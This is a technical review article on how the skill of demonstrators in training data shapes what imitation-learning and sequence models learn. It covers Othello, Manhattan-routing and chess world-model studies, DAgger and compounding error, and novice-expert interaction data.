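# How the competence of agents in training data shapes what models learn about agents

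## What recorded behaviour can reveal about goals, skill and rules

Many machine-learning systems learn from records of what others did. A chess model may train on millions of games that people played online, a driving system on hours of human driving, and a language model on text that people wrote. Each record is a trajectory, a sequence of situations and the actions someone took in them, and the person or program that produced it is the demonstrator. Demonstrators differ in what they want and in how well they go about getting it, which is their competence or skill. Beginners and grandmasters play chess by the same rules and both try to win, but they make very different moves, so a model trained on beginners' games will not learn the same things as a model trained on grandmasters' games.

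### Rules, goals and skill

A trajectory gives evidence about the rules of the world, the agent's goal and the agent's skill. The rules determine which situations exist, which actions are possible, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. Researchers usually write the goal as a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score for how much the agent wants it. The agent's policy describes what it actually does, as the probability of each action in each situation.

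In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on observations of artificial agents moving around small grid worlds. They treated states, actions and transitions as part of the world, and rewards and policies as part of the agents. They did not assume that an agent's policy was a good one for its rewards, so agents could differ in skill. Skill depends on how well a policy serves a goal, so nobody can judge it from the policy alone. For example, a chess player who keeps giving away the queen is playing badly if the goal is to win, but fairly well if the goal is to lose.

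Given two of these items, it is often possible to work out another. Planning starts from the rules and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the rules and a policy and infers the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, supplied the remaining side of the triangle, from a policy and its goals to the rules. Their agent accepts goals made up of as many as n successive sub-goals, and for each it achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance of success. They proved that an observer who can put suitable goals to this agent can recover any transition probability P with an error of at most

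√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an action that works half the time, with n = 51, the error bound is 0.10 if the agent is perfect and 0.14 if it achieves only half the best possible success rate. A more competent agent's behaviour therefore reveals more about its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, though the recovered world model is worse for them. Both proofs require an observer who can choose goals and test the agent on them, which is impossible with an archive of recordings.

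### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a model to produce the actions that demonstrators took. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Training adjusts the policy to give those actions as much probability as possible, regardless of whether they were good.

Next-token prediction on text is a form of imitation learning. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single character), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Transcendence* to train chess models on the written move lists of online games. The models received no picture of the board, no statement of the rules and no player ratings, so anything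 they learned about the pieces or about bad moves had to come from the order of the characters. Ordinary text comes from a much wider range of demonstrators. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting how a web forum discussion will continue requires simulating the people in it, including their goals, dispositions and writing styles.

### Why the model fits a mixture of its demonstrators

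Suppose that the data come from several demonstrators (or kinds of demonstrator) with policies π₁, π₂ and so on, that demonstrator i contributed a share wᵢ of the trajectories, and that nothing in the data says who is who. Let h be the history seen so far in one trajectory. The prediction that minimises the training loss is then

P(a | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ(h) πᵢ(a | h), where wᵢ(h) ∝ wᵢ × Πₜ πᵢ(aₜ | hₜ).

The product runs over the actions already taken in h, where hₜ is the history before action aₜ. Each demonstrator's weight is its original share multiplied by the probability that it would have taken the recorded actions, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The world's responses cancel because they depend on the rules, not on who is acting.

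Training favours a model that keeps track of who is probably playing, even if no one has told it that there are two kinds of player. For example, a model might train on 1,000 recordings, half by experts who find the good move 90% of the time and half by novices who find it 30% of the time. The first move is good in 450 expert recordings and 150 novice ones, so the best prediction for the chance of a good first move is 0.60. Experts made three quarters of the 600 recordings that began well, so in those recordings the chance of a second good move is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. A model that still predicted 0.60 for the second move would have a higher loss than one that predicted 0.75.

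Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built an imitator that explicitly computes such weights over a list of candidate demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simpler case, in which an expert drawn at random handles each situation. Past actions then give no information about which expert acts next, so the weights stay equal and the model learns the plain average of the experts. They proved that sampling directly from this average never outperforms the best expert, but that lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates choices on the most likely action, can make the model do so.

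According to Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) matches the formula exactly only with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation. In a simple test, they trained a small transformer on sequences of zeros and ones, each with its own hidden frequency of ones, then showed it 32 digits of which 5 were ones. The range of frequencies implied by its continuations closely matched the range given by Bayes' rule. But *Position* (2026), a paper on applying Bayesian principles to systems of AI agents, cites tests in which large language models' predictions broke consistency conditions that Bayesian predictions satisfy under standard assumptions. The mixture is therefore a good first guess at what a model trained on the whole internet has learned, but the model may not match it.

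The population of demonstrators also shapes what a model predicts about a new agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed this with agents that had no goals, only fixed probabilities of moving in each direction. In one population each agent stuck almost entirely to a single direction, and in another the agents were far more erratic. A new agent's first observed move was therefore much stronger evidence about its next move in the first population than in the second. The networks' predictions were close to the Bayesian optimum for the population they were trained on, and worse for agents drawn from a different one.

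A model trained to predict can go wrong when it begins to act, because its own actions then enter the history. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert in the training data always knew where the prize was and opened that box. A model that imitates the expert without that knowledge picks a box at random, then treats the choice as the expert's and predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half. The paper's remedy is to update the weights only on what the world does in response to the model's actions, and not on the actions themselves.

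A model could also infer skill from recorded behaviour, since a few weak moves in a game's history make it more likely that the player is weak. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) found that a chess model's win rate against a basic engine fell from 69.6% to 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. He suggests the model may have been predicting the play of unskilled people, though the drop could also have occurred because such positions were unlike those in its training data.

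### Boltzmann rationality and a worked example

To reason about skill in general, researchers need a formula that links a goal to imperfect behaviour. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value to the agent of taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose any action. As β grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best action. When β is negative, the agent favours worse actions, and does so more strongly as β decreases.

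Under this model, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. At β = 1, an action worth 1 less than the best is about 37% as likely as the best, and an action worth 5 less is under 1% as likely. Other definitions of skill ignore the size of a mistake. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) train imitators on demonstrators of unknown quality. They define expertise as the probability that a recorded action came from the optimal policy.

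*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews the arguments for the Boltzmann formula but judges it too simple to capture how people choose. One of those arguments is that the formula gives the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution that fits certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object that the formula accounts for how good an action is but not for how hard it was to find. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for blue when the route to orange is hard to find. If that route is no longer than before but is harder to find, the formula cannot explain the switch.

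The formula is still the simplest way to see how skill and goals interact. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses it to let a robot guess which task a person is walking towards. In a simpler version of that problem, an agent on a line is heading either for A, at one end, or for B, at the other. A step towards its goal is worth 1 more than a step away, so the chance of a step in the right direction is e^β / (e^β + 1). An observer who knows β initially considers A and B equally likely, then sees two steps towards A. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^β.

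| β | Chance of a step towards the goal | Belief in A after two steps towards A | Predicted chance of a third step towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

The last column applies the mixture formula, with one policy for agents that want A and another for agents that want B. At β = 0 the steps are random, so no number of them would reveal the goal. At β = 3 two steps are almost enough to identify it. If β were −1, the same two steps would make B the likely goal, with probability 0.88, but the predicted chance of a third step towards A would still be 0.68. Odd goals and poor skill can thus produce the same recorded behaviour, and a model can predict that behaviour well even when its predictions don't reveal which of the two produced it.

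Skilled behaviour does not always reveal a goal. If goals A and B lie beyond a fork at the end of a long corridor, the best step before the fork is the same for both, so even a perfect expert's steps leave the odds between them unchanged. The steps are still strong evidence of skill, since ten straight steps have a probability of about 0.6 for an agent with β = 3 and about 0.001 for one that moves at random. They also show that the rules allow passage along the corridor, but the expert tries none of the side doors.

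### Measuring skill, and looking inside the model

Chess is popular in this research because nearly all players are trying to win, so researchers can treat the goal as known, and because Elo ratings measure skill. A player's Elo rating is computed from their results against rated opponents. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

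Researchers often use a linear probe to test whether a network has picked up such facts. The probe is a simple classifier that they train to predict a fact from the network's internal activations. If it succeeds on new examples, and does clearly better than a probe trained on a network with random weights, then the activations encode the fact in an accessible form, whether or not the network uses it.

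Karvonen's probes identified the contents of each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy and distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached about 75% and 69%. The same model had therefore learned something about both the state of the game and the players' skill.

When a model predicts human moves for a specified rating, a novice's move is poor evidence that the model lacks an expert's grasp of the position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Maia-2, on positions picked because a higher specified rating changes its choice from a blunder to the best move. It chose the best move 14% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89% of the time for ratings of 1800 to 1999, while probes for 172 chess concepts stayed at about 96% accuracy across ratings.

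The practical questions about these models arise in a definite order. The choice of data comes first, because a model cannot learn from behaviour that nobody recorded or kept, and because random, amateur and expert demonstrators expose different parts of the world. The next step, after training, is to check what the model learned about the rules and about the people who acted under them. It makes sense to use the model only after these checks, and using it means deciding whose level of play or judgement it should reproduce. Inferring what the demonstrators valued comes last, because it requires an account of the rules and an assumption about skill.

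## Choosing random or expert behaviour to teach the rules of a world

Experts rarely make bad moves, so a model trained on records of their play has little evidence about whether a missing move is illegal or merely bad. In chess, for example, a rook cannot move diagonally, but a player may legally leave the queen where a pawn can take it for nothing. For any given position, a collection of grandmaster games may contain no example of either move.

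Next-token prediction does not separate legal moves that experts avoid from illegal moves, because the training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the moves that players made. Suppose that experts make a certain blunder once in every 100,000 visits to a position, but a model gives it a probability of one in a million, much as it would an illegal move. The model's average loss in that position would be only about 0.000014 higher than if it had the right probability, so training does very little to correct the error.

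The expert's blunder may also be missing from the data altogether. A move played with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing in n visits to the position. If a player picks at random among 30 legal moves, 136 visits reduce that chance to 1% for any given move. If an expert plays the blunder with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the same reduction takes about 460,000 visits.

A network doesn't need to see every move in every position, though. A rook move that would be a blunder in one position is the best move in another, so expert games do show how rooks move. Only experiments can show how much of the rules a model recovers from such scattered evidence.

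When agents choose legal moves at random, every legal move has a fair chance of appearing, so a move that is repeatedly absent is probably illegal. But random moves (β = 0) reveal no goal, and a model that imitates them will play legal moves without pursuing one.

### Othello: championship games and random games

The case for random data began with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two small transformers with the same architecture on different collections of games. One collection held about 140,000 games from human championships, of which they used 80% for training. The other held 20 million training games of random legal moves. The models saw only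 the names of the squares in the order they were played.

On held-out games, the championship model's top predicted move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game model and 93.29% for an untrained network. The random-game model had not simply memorised its data, because its error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers retrained it without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible first moves.

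Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks, called probes, to read the board from the models' activations. At the best layer, the probes misread 1.7% of squares in the random-game model, 9.4% in the championship model and about 25% in an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes also work, reaching 99.6% accuracy on the random-game model once they labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

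Li and colleagues also tested what each model's predictions depended on, by altering the encoded state of one square at a time and measuring how much the probability of the model's preferred move changed. In the random-game model, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered as well, as one would expect if it had learned to predict strategic play.

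Later results confirm that enough random play can teach Othello's rules almost completely. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on 20 million sampled games for each of several versions of Othello. The predictions of models trained on a single version scored between 0.988 and 0.997, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the true distribution of legal moves and 0 means guessing evenly among all moves.

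None of this shows that randomness caused the difference in the 2022 experiment, because the random collection was also about 180 times larger than the championship training set. Li and colleagues described the two datasets as a contrast between quantity and quality.

### Manhattan: shortest paths and random walks

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, moved the comparison to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions leading from one to the other. The researchers built three sets of routes:

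- **Shortest paths** joined the start and end points of real taxi rides by the shortest route.
- **Noisy shortest paths** did the same after random changes to the lengths of the streets, which imitated traffic.
- **Random walks** took a random legal turn at every intersection, and the destination was wherever the walk ended.

All three models scored very well on ordinary tests. Their most likely next turn was legal almost every time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The shortest-paths model found the shortest path for 97% of the origin–destination pairs in the test set, none of which had appeared in training.

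Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why a high rate of legal predictions is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh will still predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A test must look much further ahead than the next move to find out whether a model keeps track of the columns.

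They therefore designed two tests that use longer continuations. In the Manhattan world, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold ε, which the researchers set at 1%.

The compression test uses two different routes to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model that has learned the map should accept the same continuations after each. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first route and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair of routes scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise, and compression precision is the average score across pairs.

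The distinction test compares routes that lead to two different states, q₁ and q₂. The true boundary between them is the set of continuations that are legal from both states until the last step, which is legal only from q₁. Distinction recall is the share of this boundary that the model accepts after the route to q₁ and rejects after the route to q₂. Distinction precision measures how much of the boundary implied by the model's predictions is correct.

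| Training routes | Sequences | Model parameters | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always told different states apart, but for half of the states it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes included nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations.

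These failures matter when a driver has to leave the planned route. The researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always keeping the destination reachable. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-paths model and from 96% to 52% for the noisy one. With a 10% chance, they fell to 8% and 3%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

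The acceptance threshold means the test can confuse bad moves with illegal ones. A perfect imitator of drivers who always take the shortest path would give almost no probability to a legal but roundabout turn, so the test would record that turn as rejected. The test routes were also random walks, which only one of the models had trained on. But the threshold cannot explain most of the gap. With a threshold of 0.01% instead of 1%, distinction recall was still only 0.29 for the shortest-paths model, against 0.97 for the random-walk model. The detour results don't depend on a threshold, because in that test the model's own first choices led to invalid routes.

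Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their tests to the two Othello models from 2022. Compression precision was 0.00 for the model trained on championship games and 0.98 for the model trained on random games. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally, while the random-game model completed 97%.

### Chess models under attack

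The comparison gave a different result in chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal history. They could not check every history, so they built opponents that search for a history after which the model makes an illegal move.

The researchers trained 24 models, one for each combination of six collections of chess games and four training objectives. Three collections held random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others held 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games in which the superhuman program Stockfish played other engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the model to spread its probability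 over all legal moves. The other two combined each of these with the task of reporting the board position, which made almost no difference to soundness.

In the main experiment, each game began with ten moves from the model's training data. The adversary then played legal moves as White, and the model replied with its most likely move. The adversary won if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. Some adversaries were weak, such as one that moved at random. The strongest played the legal move after which the model would give the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

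No model was sound, but with ordinary next-token prediction, the strongest adversary defeated the model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time and the Lichess model about 39% of the time. The random mover defeated the first model in 67% of games and the Lichess model in 11%. A large set of human games therefore seemed to teach the rules better than a large set of random ones.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model was keeping games in positions like those in its training data. It had learned to predict moves that were good as well as legal, so it concentrated its probability on a few moves, which tended to lead to such positions. To test this, they began games with random legal moves instead of familiar openings. The strongest adversary's success rate against the Lichess model rose to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The random mover's success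 rate rose to 24%, 36% and 50% respectively.

Even 86% is lower than the 97% for the random-game model on familiar openings, so this result doesn't show that random games would have been the better choice. The success rates are also measured per game rather than per move, which puts models that play aimlessly at a disadvantage because their games last longer. Against the random mover, games averaged 107 moves for the model trained on 10 million random games and 50 for the Lichess model, presumably because a model that imitates decent players soon checkmates such an opponent. Many models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

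Against the random mover, the model trained on random games made illegal moves in 9% of its games, and the model trained on Lichess games did so in 5%. Adjusted for game length, the random-game model made roughly one illegal move per 1,100 moves and the Lichess model one per 1,000. The model trained on Stockfish games made about one per 430. Many of the random-game model's other failures were false declarations that the game was over, which made up about half of its losses to the strongest adversary.

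Soundness also concerns only the move that the model chooses, so a model can be sound if it finds one legal move in every position, even if it cannot identify the others. Balogh and Jelasity therefore compared the full set of legal moves with the set of moves to which each model gave at least 1% probability. The models trained on random games matched the rules more closely on this measure. As in the Manhattan tests, a 1% threshold penalises a model for correctly predicting that experts avoid a legal move. But the measure helps to explain why the two studies seem to disagree, because the Manhattan tests cover many possible continuations, while the attacks on chess models depend on a single choice in each position.

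Training a model to spread probability over all legal moves gives it information that expert games leave out, because even terrible moves are labelled as legal. Models trained this way on human games matched the full set of legal moves better than ordinarily trained models did. They also played aimlessly. The random mover beat the Lichess version in 91% of games, which lasted 132 moves on average. The method requires a program that can list the legal moves, so it cannot be used where the rules are unknown.

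The kinds of illegal moves the models made also varied with their training data. Models trained on random games mostly made errors with king moves, while those trained by next-token prediction on large sets of Stockfish or human games mostly made errors with pawn moves.

### Is random data better, or is there just more of it?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act as agents, gives the usual explanation for these results, which is that random play probably covers all regions of the state space while human play covers only a small part. To test this explanation, one would train identical models on equal amounts of random and expert data and compare them on the same positions. None of the experiments above does all of this.

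In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on championship or random games from the 2022 Othello data, each with and without earlier training on text. With 20,000 games, all 14 models predicted fewer illegal moves after training on championship games than after training on random ones. For GPT-2 without earlier training on text, the error rate was 17.7% after championship games and 26.8% after random games. For Mistral, the rates were 14.8% and 34.4%. With 2,000 games, 13 of the 14 models predicted fewer illegal moves after training on championship games.

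It took far more random games than championship games to match the championship results. In every case, models trained on 2 million random games had a higher error rate than models trained on the full championship set of roughly 120,000. Error rates fell below 0.1% only with the full random set of about 20 million games.

However, Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on, and expert play is easier to predict. A model can score well on championship games by learning common openings and popular replies. The results show that expert games are a more efficient way to learn legal moves in expert positions, but not which model would do better in an unusual position.

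The chess study includes two fairly well-matched datasets, one of 500,000 random games and one of 500,000 Millionbase games. At this size, neither was clearly better. Models trained on each with next-token prediction made legal moves about 96% of the time on their own kind of game, and a variant of the strongest attack defeated both in almost every game. The random mover defeated the random-game model in 95% of games and the Millionbase model in 82%. But an adversary that played the moves the model under attack rated most likely defeated the random-game model in only 42% of games and the Millionbase model in 51%.

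The Manhattan study is better evidence that coverage matters. The noisy model had over ten times as many training sequences as the shortest-paths model and about 17 times as many parameters. Its compression precision was still no higher, and its distinction recall was only 0.24, compared with 0.20. The random-walk model was the same size as the noisy one and trained on about three times as many sequences, and its recall was 1.00. A threefold increase in data is unlikely to have produced that jump when a tenfold increase did so little. The kind of route is the more likely cause, though a random-walk model trained on 2.9 million sequences would have settled the question.

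Networks can also learn more about the rules from human games than they do by training to predict the next move. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human chess games to predict the exact state of the game after every move. Their largest networks recovered the complete state in at least 99.95% of human positions. On random games of the same length, accuracy ranged from 96.60% to 99.03%, depending on the type of network. On full-length random games, the best network reached about 80% and one fell to 61%. Human games labelled this way therefore taught the networks most of how moves change the board. The task involved only legal moves, so it doesn't show whether the networks could have told a bad move from an illegal one.

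Random play can also miss rules that matter only in situations that players reach by playing well. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied language models that write a game's rules as a computer program, which a planning algorithm uses to choose moves. The usual check compares the program with the real game on random games. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break rule that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without this rule could pass the check with 100% accuracy, and it was correct on at least 98% of the positions that the planner examined. But the planner that used it scored 40% against a planner with the true rules, whereas evenly matched planners would each score about 50%.

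If a rule comes into play in a fraction r of random games, a sample of N such games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. At r = 0.025, a sample of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time and a sample of 100 misses it 8% of the time. If a rule comes into play in one random game in a million, even a sample of 100,000 games misses it about 90% of the time. These experiments concern programs, not sequence models, but the arithmetic applies to any training set of random games, so random play covers every part of a world only if the world is small or the sample is very large.

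### Choosing data for a purpose

Expert records are the natural choice for a model that only has to do what experts do in ordinary conditions. Training on them takes far less data, and the shortest-paths model got good results with the smallest network and the fewest routes of the three. Detours can reveal what such a model has failed to learn, while held-out expert data won't, because it has the same gaps as the training data. A simple test is to replace 1% of the model's actions with random legal ones. If illegal behaviour then rises sharply, the model needs wider data, which could be random behaviour or examples of recovery from mistakes.

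A model used to determine which actions are possible, such as a simulator or a checker of other agents' plans, needs evidence about actions that no sensible agent would take. Random legal behaviour provides this evidence, though the Othello results suggest that even a simple world may require millions of games. If a program can already list the legal actions, training on the full list is more direct. The compression and distinction tests suit this kind of model because they cover everything it accepts, not just its first choice. They require access to the true rules, and it is sensible to run them at several thresholds.

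Planning well requires knowledge of both strange positions and the ones that skilled play leads to. A mixture of random and expert records should cover both, but none of these studies trained a sequence model on one, so the best proportions are unknown. A model trained on such a mixture may also start to play aimlessly after a few odd moves unless the data show who is acting.

Researchers often can't collect random behaviour. A car that turned at random would be dangerous, and human writing has no obvious equivalent of random legal play. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes human writing as covering only what people found worth describing. Researchers must then choose between kinds of human records, and the remaining safeguard is to test the model on a different kind of behaviour from the kind it was trained on.

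Adding a little competent play to random data can also expose errors that random play misses. In another of Aguilar Martín's experiments, a program with a faulty rule for inferring hidden information passed a check on 2,000 random games with no mismatches, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of those random games with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault.

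## Adding novices' mistakes and corrections to expert demonstrations

An expert driver rarely drifts onto the verge, so recordings of expert driving seldom show how to steer back. A model that imitates them will eventually make a small error and reach a situation the expert never entered, where another error is more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. The Manhattan model trained on shortest paths failed similarly when random turns took it off its route.

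One remedy is to record what happens after mistakes. This usually adds less competent behaviour to the training data, so a model may learn the mistakes along with the recoveries.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that an imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and that an episode lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier proof by two of them that the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because a mistake can occur at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, make every later step go wrong too, adding as much as T to the total cost. If ε = 0.001, an imitator that never recovers from a mistake takes on average about 5 wrong actions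 in an episode of 100 steps and about 19 in one of 200. If mistakes didn't compound, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

A better bound, uTε, applies when ε measures the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small, and doubling the episode length T only doubles the bound on the extra cost.

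Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to achieve a low error rate in those situations. It first trains a model to imitate recordings of an expert. The model then acts, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the existing data, trains a new model on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor model would otherwise reach situations that a better one never will. The model's mistakes therefore affect which situations are in the training data, but every action in the data comes from the expert.

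The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and plain imitation can do better. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied experts who always take the same action in the same situation. They assumed that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under the logarithmic loss, which next-token prediction also uses, the guaranteed shortfall from the expert then grows in proportion to T rather than T². They proved that collecting corrections online cannot improve on this without further assumptions. They still expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that a good fit to expert data guarantees only that the imitator matches the expert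 near the expert's own trajectories.

### A novice and an expert on a grid

Ordinary records of experts helping beginners, such as forum threads where an experienced programmer debugs a beginner's code, contain the actions of both. In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) built a simple artificial version of such records to find out what a model learns from them.

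Their agents moved north, south, east or west on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each grid had one to four rectangular zones of high-penalty cells, with sides three to six cells long. Agents gained 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 20 for entering a high-penalty cell or 1 for entering any other cell. The expert took the best route under these rewards. The novice headed for the same goal but ignored the extra penalty, so it sometimes walked straight through a zone. The expert took over and completed the route only if the novice spent two consecutive actions in high-penalty cells. The novice planned perfectly for the wrong reward function, so its mistakes were entirely systematic.

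For each of ten grids, the researchers trained one small transformer on 100,000 expert routes and another on 100,000 interactions between a novice and an expert. Each record began with the start and goal, which were never costly cells. The models then produced routes for three sets of 320 new start-goal pairs. The researchers counted how often a route matched the expert's exactly and how often it was at least a valid path to the goal.

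| Trials | What they involve | Trained on expert routes | Trained on interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The novice's route happens to match the expert's | Generally good | Generally good |
| Hazardous | The novice's route would cross a costly zone | Generally avoided costly cells | Valid routes, but did not learn to avoid costly cells |
| Recovery | The route starts in a costly cell | Failed to produce valid routes | Optimal routes for some pairs, valid routes for more |

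Successful imitation of the training data would produce the interaction models' failure on hazardous trials. Every interaction began with the novice, and the expert appeared only after two costly steps, so a model that predicts the opening moves well will predict the novice's moves. Recovery trials begin in a costly cell, and the expert-only training data had no examples of anyone leaving one. The interaction data had no routes that began in a costly cell either, but it included many examples of the expert leaving one.

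### Labelling who is acting

Yu and colleagues then added source labels. They put an expert label before each expert-only route, a novice label before each interaction, and another expert label at the point where the expert took over. The labels were arbitrary symbols, so they indicated only that there were two kinds of agent. The researchers varied the share of expert-only routes and tested the models on hazardous trials, with or without the expert label in the prompt.

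When only 0.5% of the records (500 of 100,000) were expert-only routes, models trained with labels and given the cue produced the optimal route about 30% of the time, while models trained without labels almost never did. The unlabelled models' success rose only in proportion to the share of expert-only routes, and giving them the cue made no difference.

Part of the benefit came from the corrections. The researchers also trained models on labelled data in which uncorrected novice routes replaced the interactions. The interactions worked better when expert-only routes made up 5% of the data or less, and above that the two worked equally well. Interactions are about 6% longer on average, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised total tokens. The corrections probably helped because they gave the model many more expert-labelled examples of leaving a costly zone, and the model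 generalised from these to avoiding one.

Labelled models failed completely on hazardous trials when the cue was missing. Randomly hiding labels during training helped modestly. Without a cue, the success rate rose only to the share of expert-only routes in the data, so with a share of 0.5% the model would find the optimal route about once in 200 attempts. With the cue, partly labelled models still did better than that share would suggest, so a developer who wants expert behaviour must still include the cue.

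### Human operators of different skill

Human novices behave less consistently than the simulated one, because they can be slow, hesitant or clumsy, each in their own way. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded six people remotely controlling simulated robot arms. They graded two operators as better, two as okay and two as worse, based on experience, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. One task, Square, involved picking up a square nut and placing it on a rod. The researchers compared a model that used only the current situation with a recurrent network, which also uses what came before.

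| Demonstrations of Square | Success using the current situation only | Success using history |
|---|---|---|
| 100 better | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 worse | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 56.7% | 74.0% |

The worse operators' demonstrations harmed the first model and helped the second, plausibly because a model with memory can use recent movements to identify what kind of operator is acting. This is consistent with the mixture formula. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, each scored at its best point, so the gap between 73.3% and 74.0% is not meaningful.

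In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings to work out how many worse demonstrations equal a better one. On Square, recurrent models needed 1.55 times as many worse demonstrations to reach the same success rate with the usual limit of 25 seconds, but only 1.11 times as many with a limit of 100 seconds. Most of the apparent lack of skill was slowness that the models had copied from the operators. On a second task, moving a can between bins, the longer limit reduced the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.61.

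Mixing operators also hurt performance, beyond the effect of including worse demonstrations. If each worse demonstration on Square were still worth 1/1.55 of a better one, a half-and-half set would need 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-better set. It actually needed 13% more than that, about 1.38 times as many. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed set did worse than the all-worse set, with 47% success against 52%. Training on both of the better operators also gave lower success than training on one of them with the same number of demonstrations, so differences in style seem to matter as well as skill.

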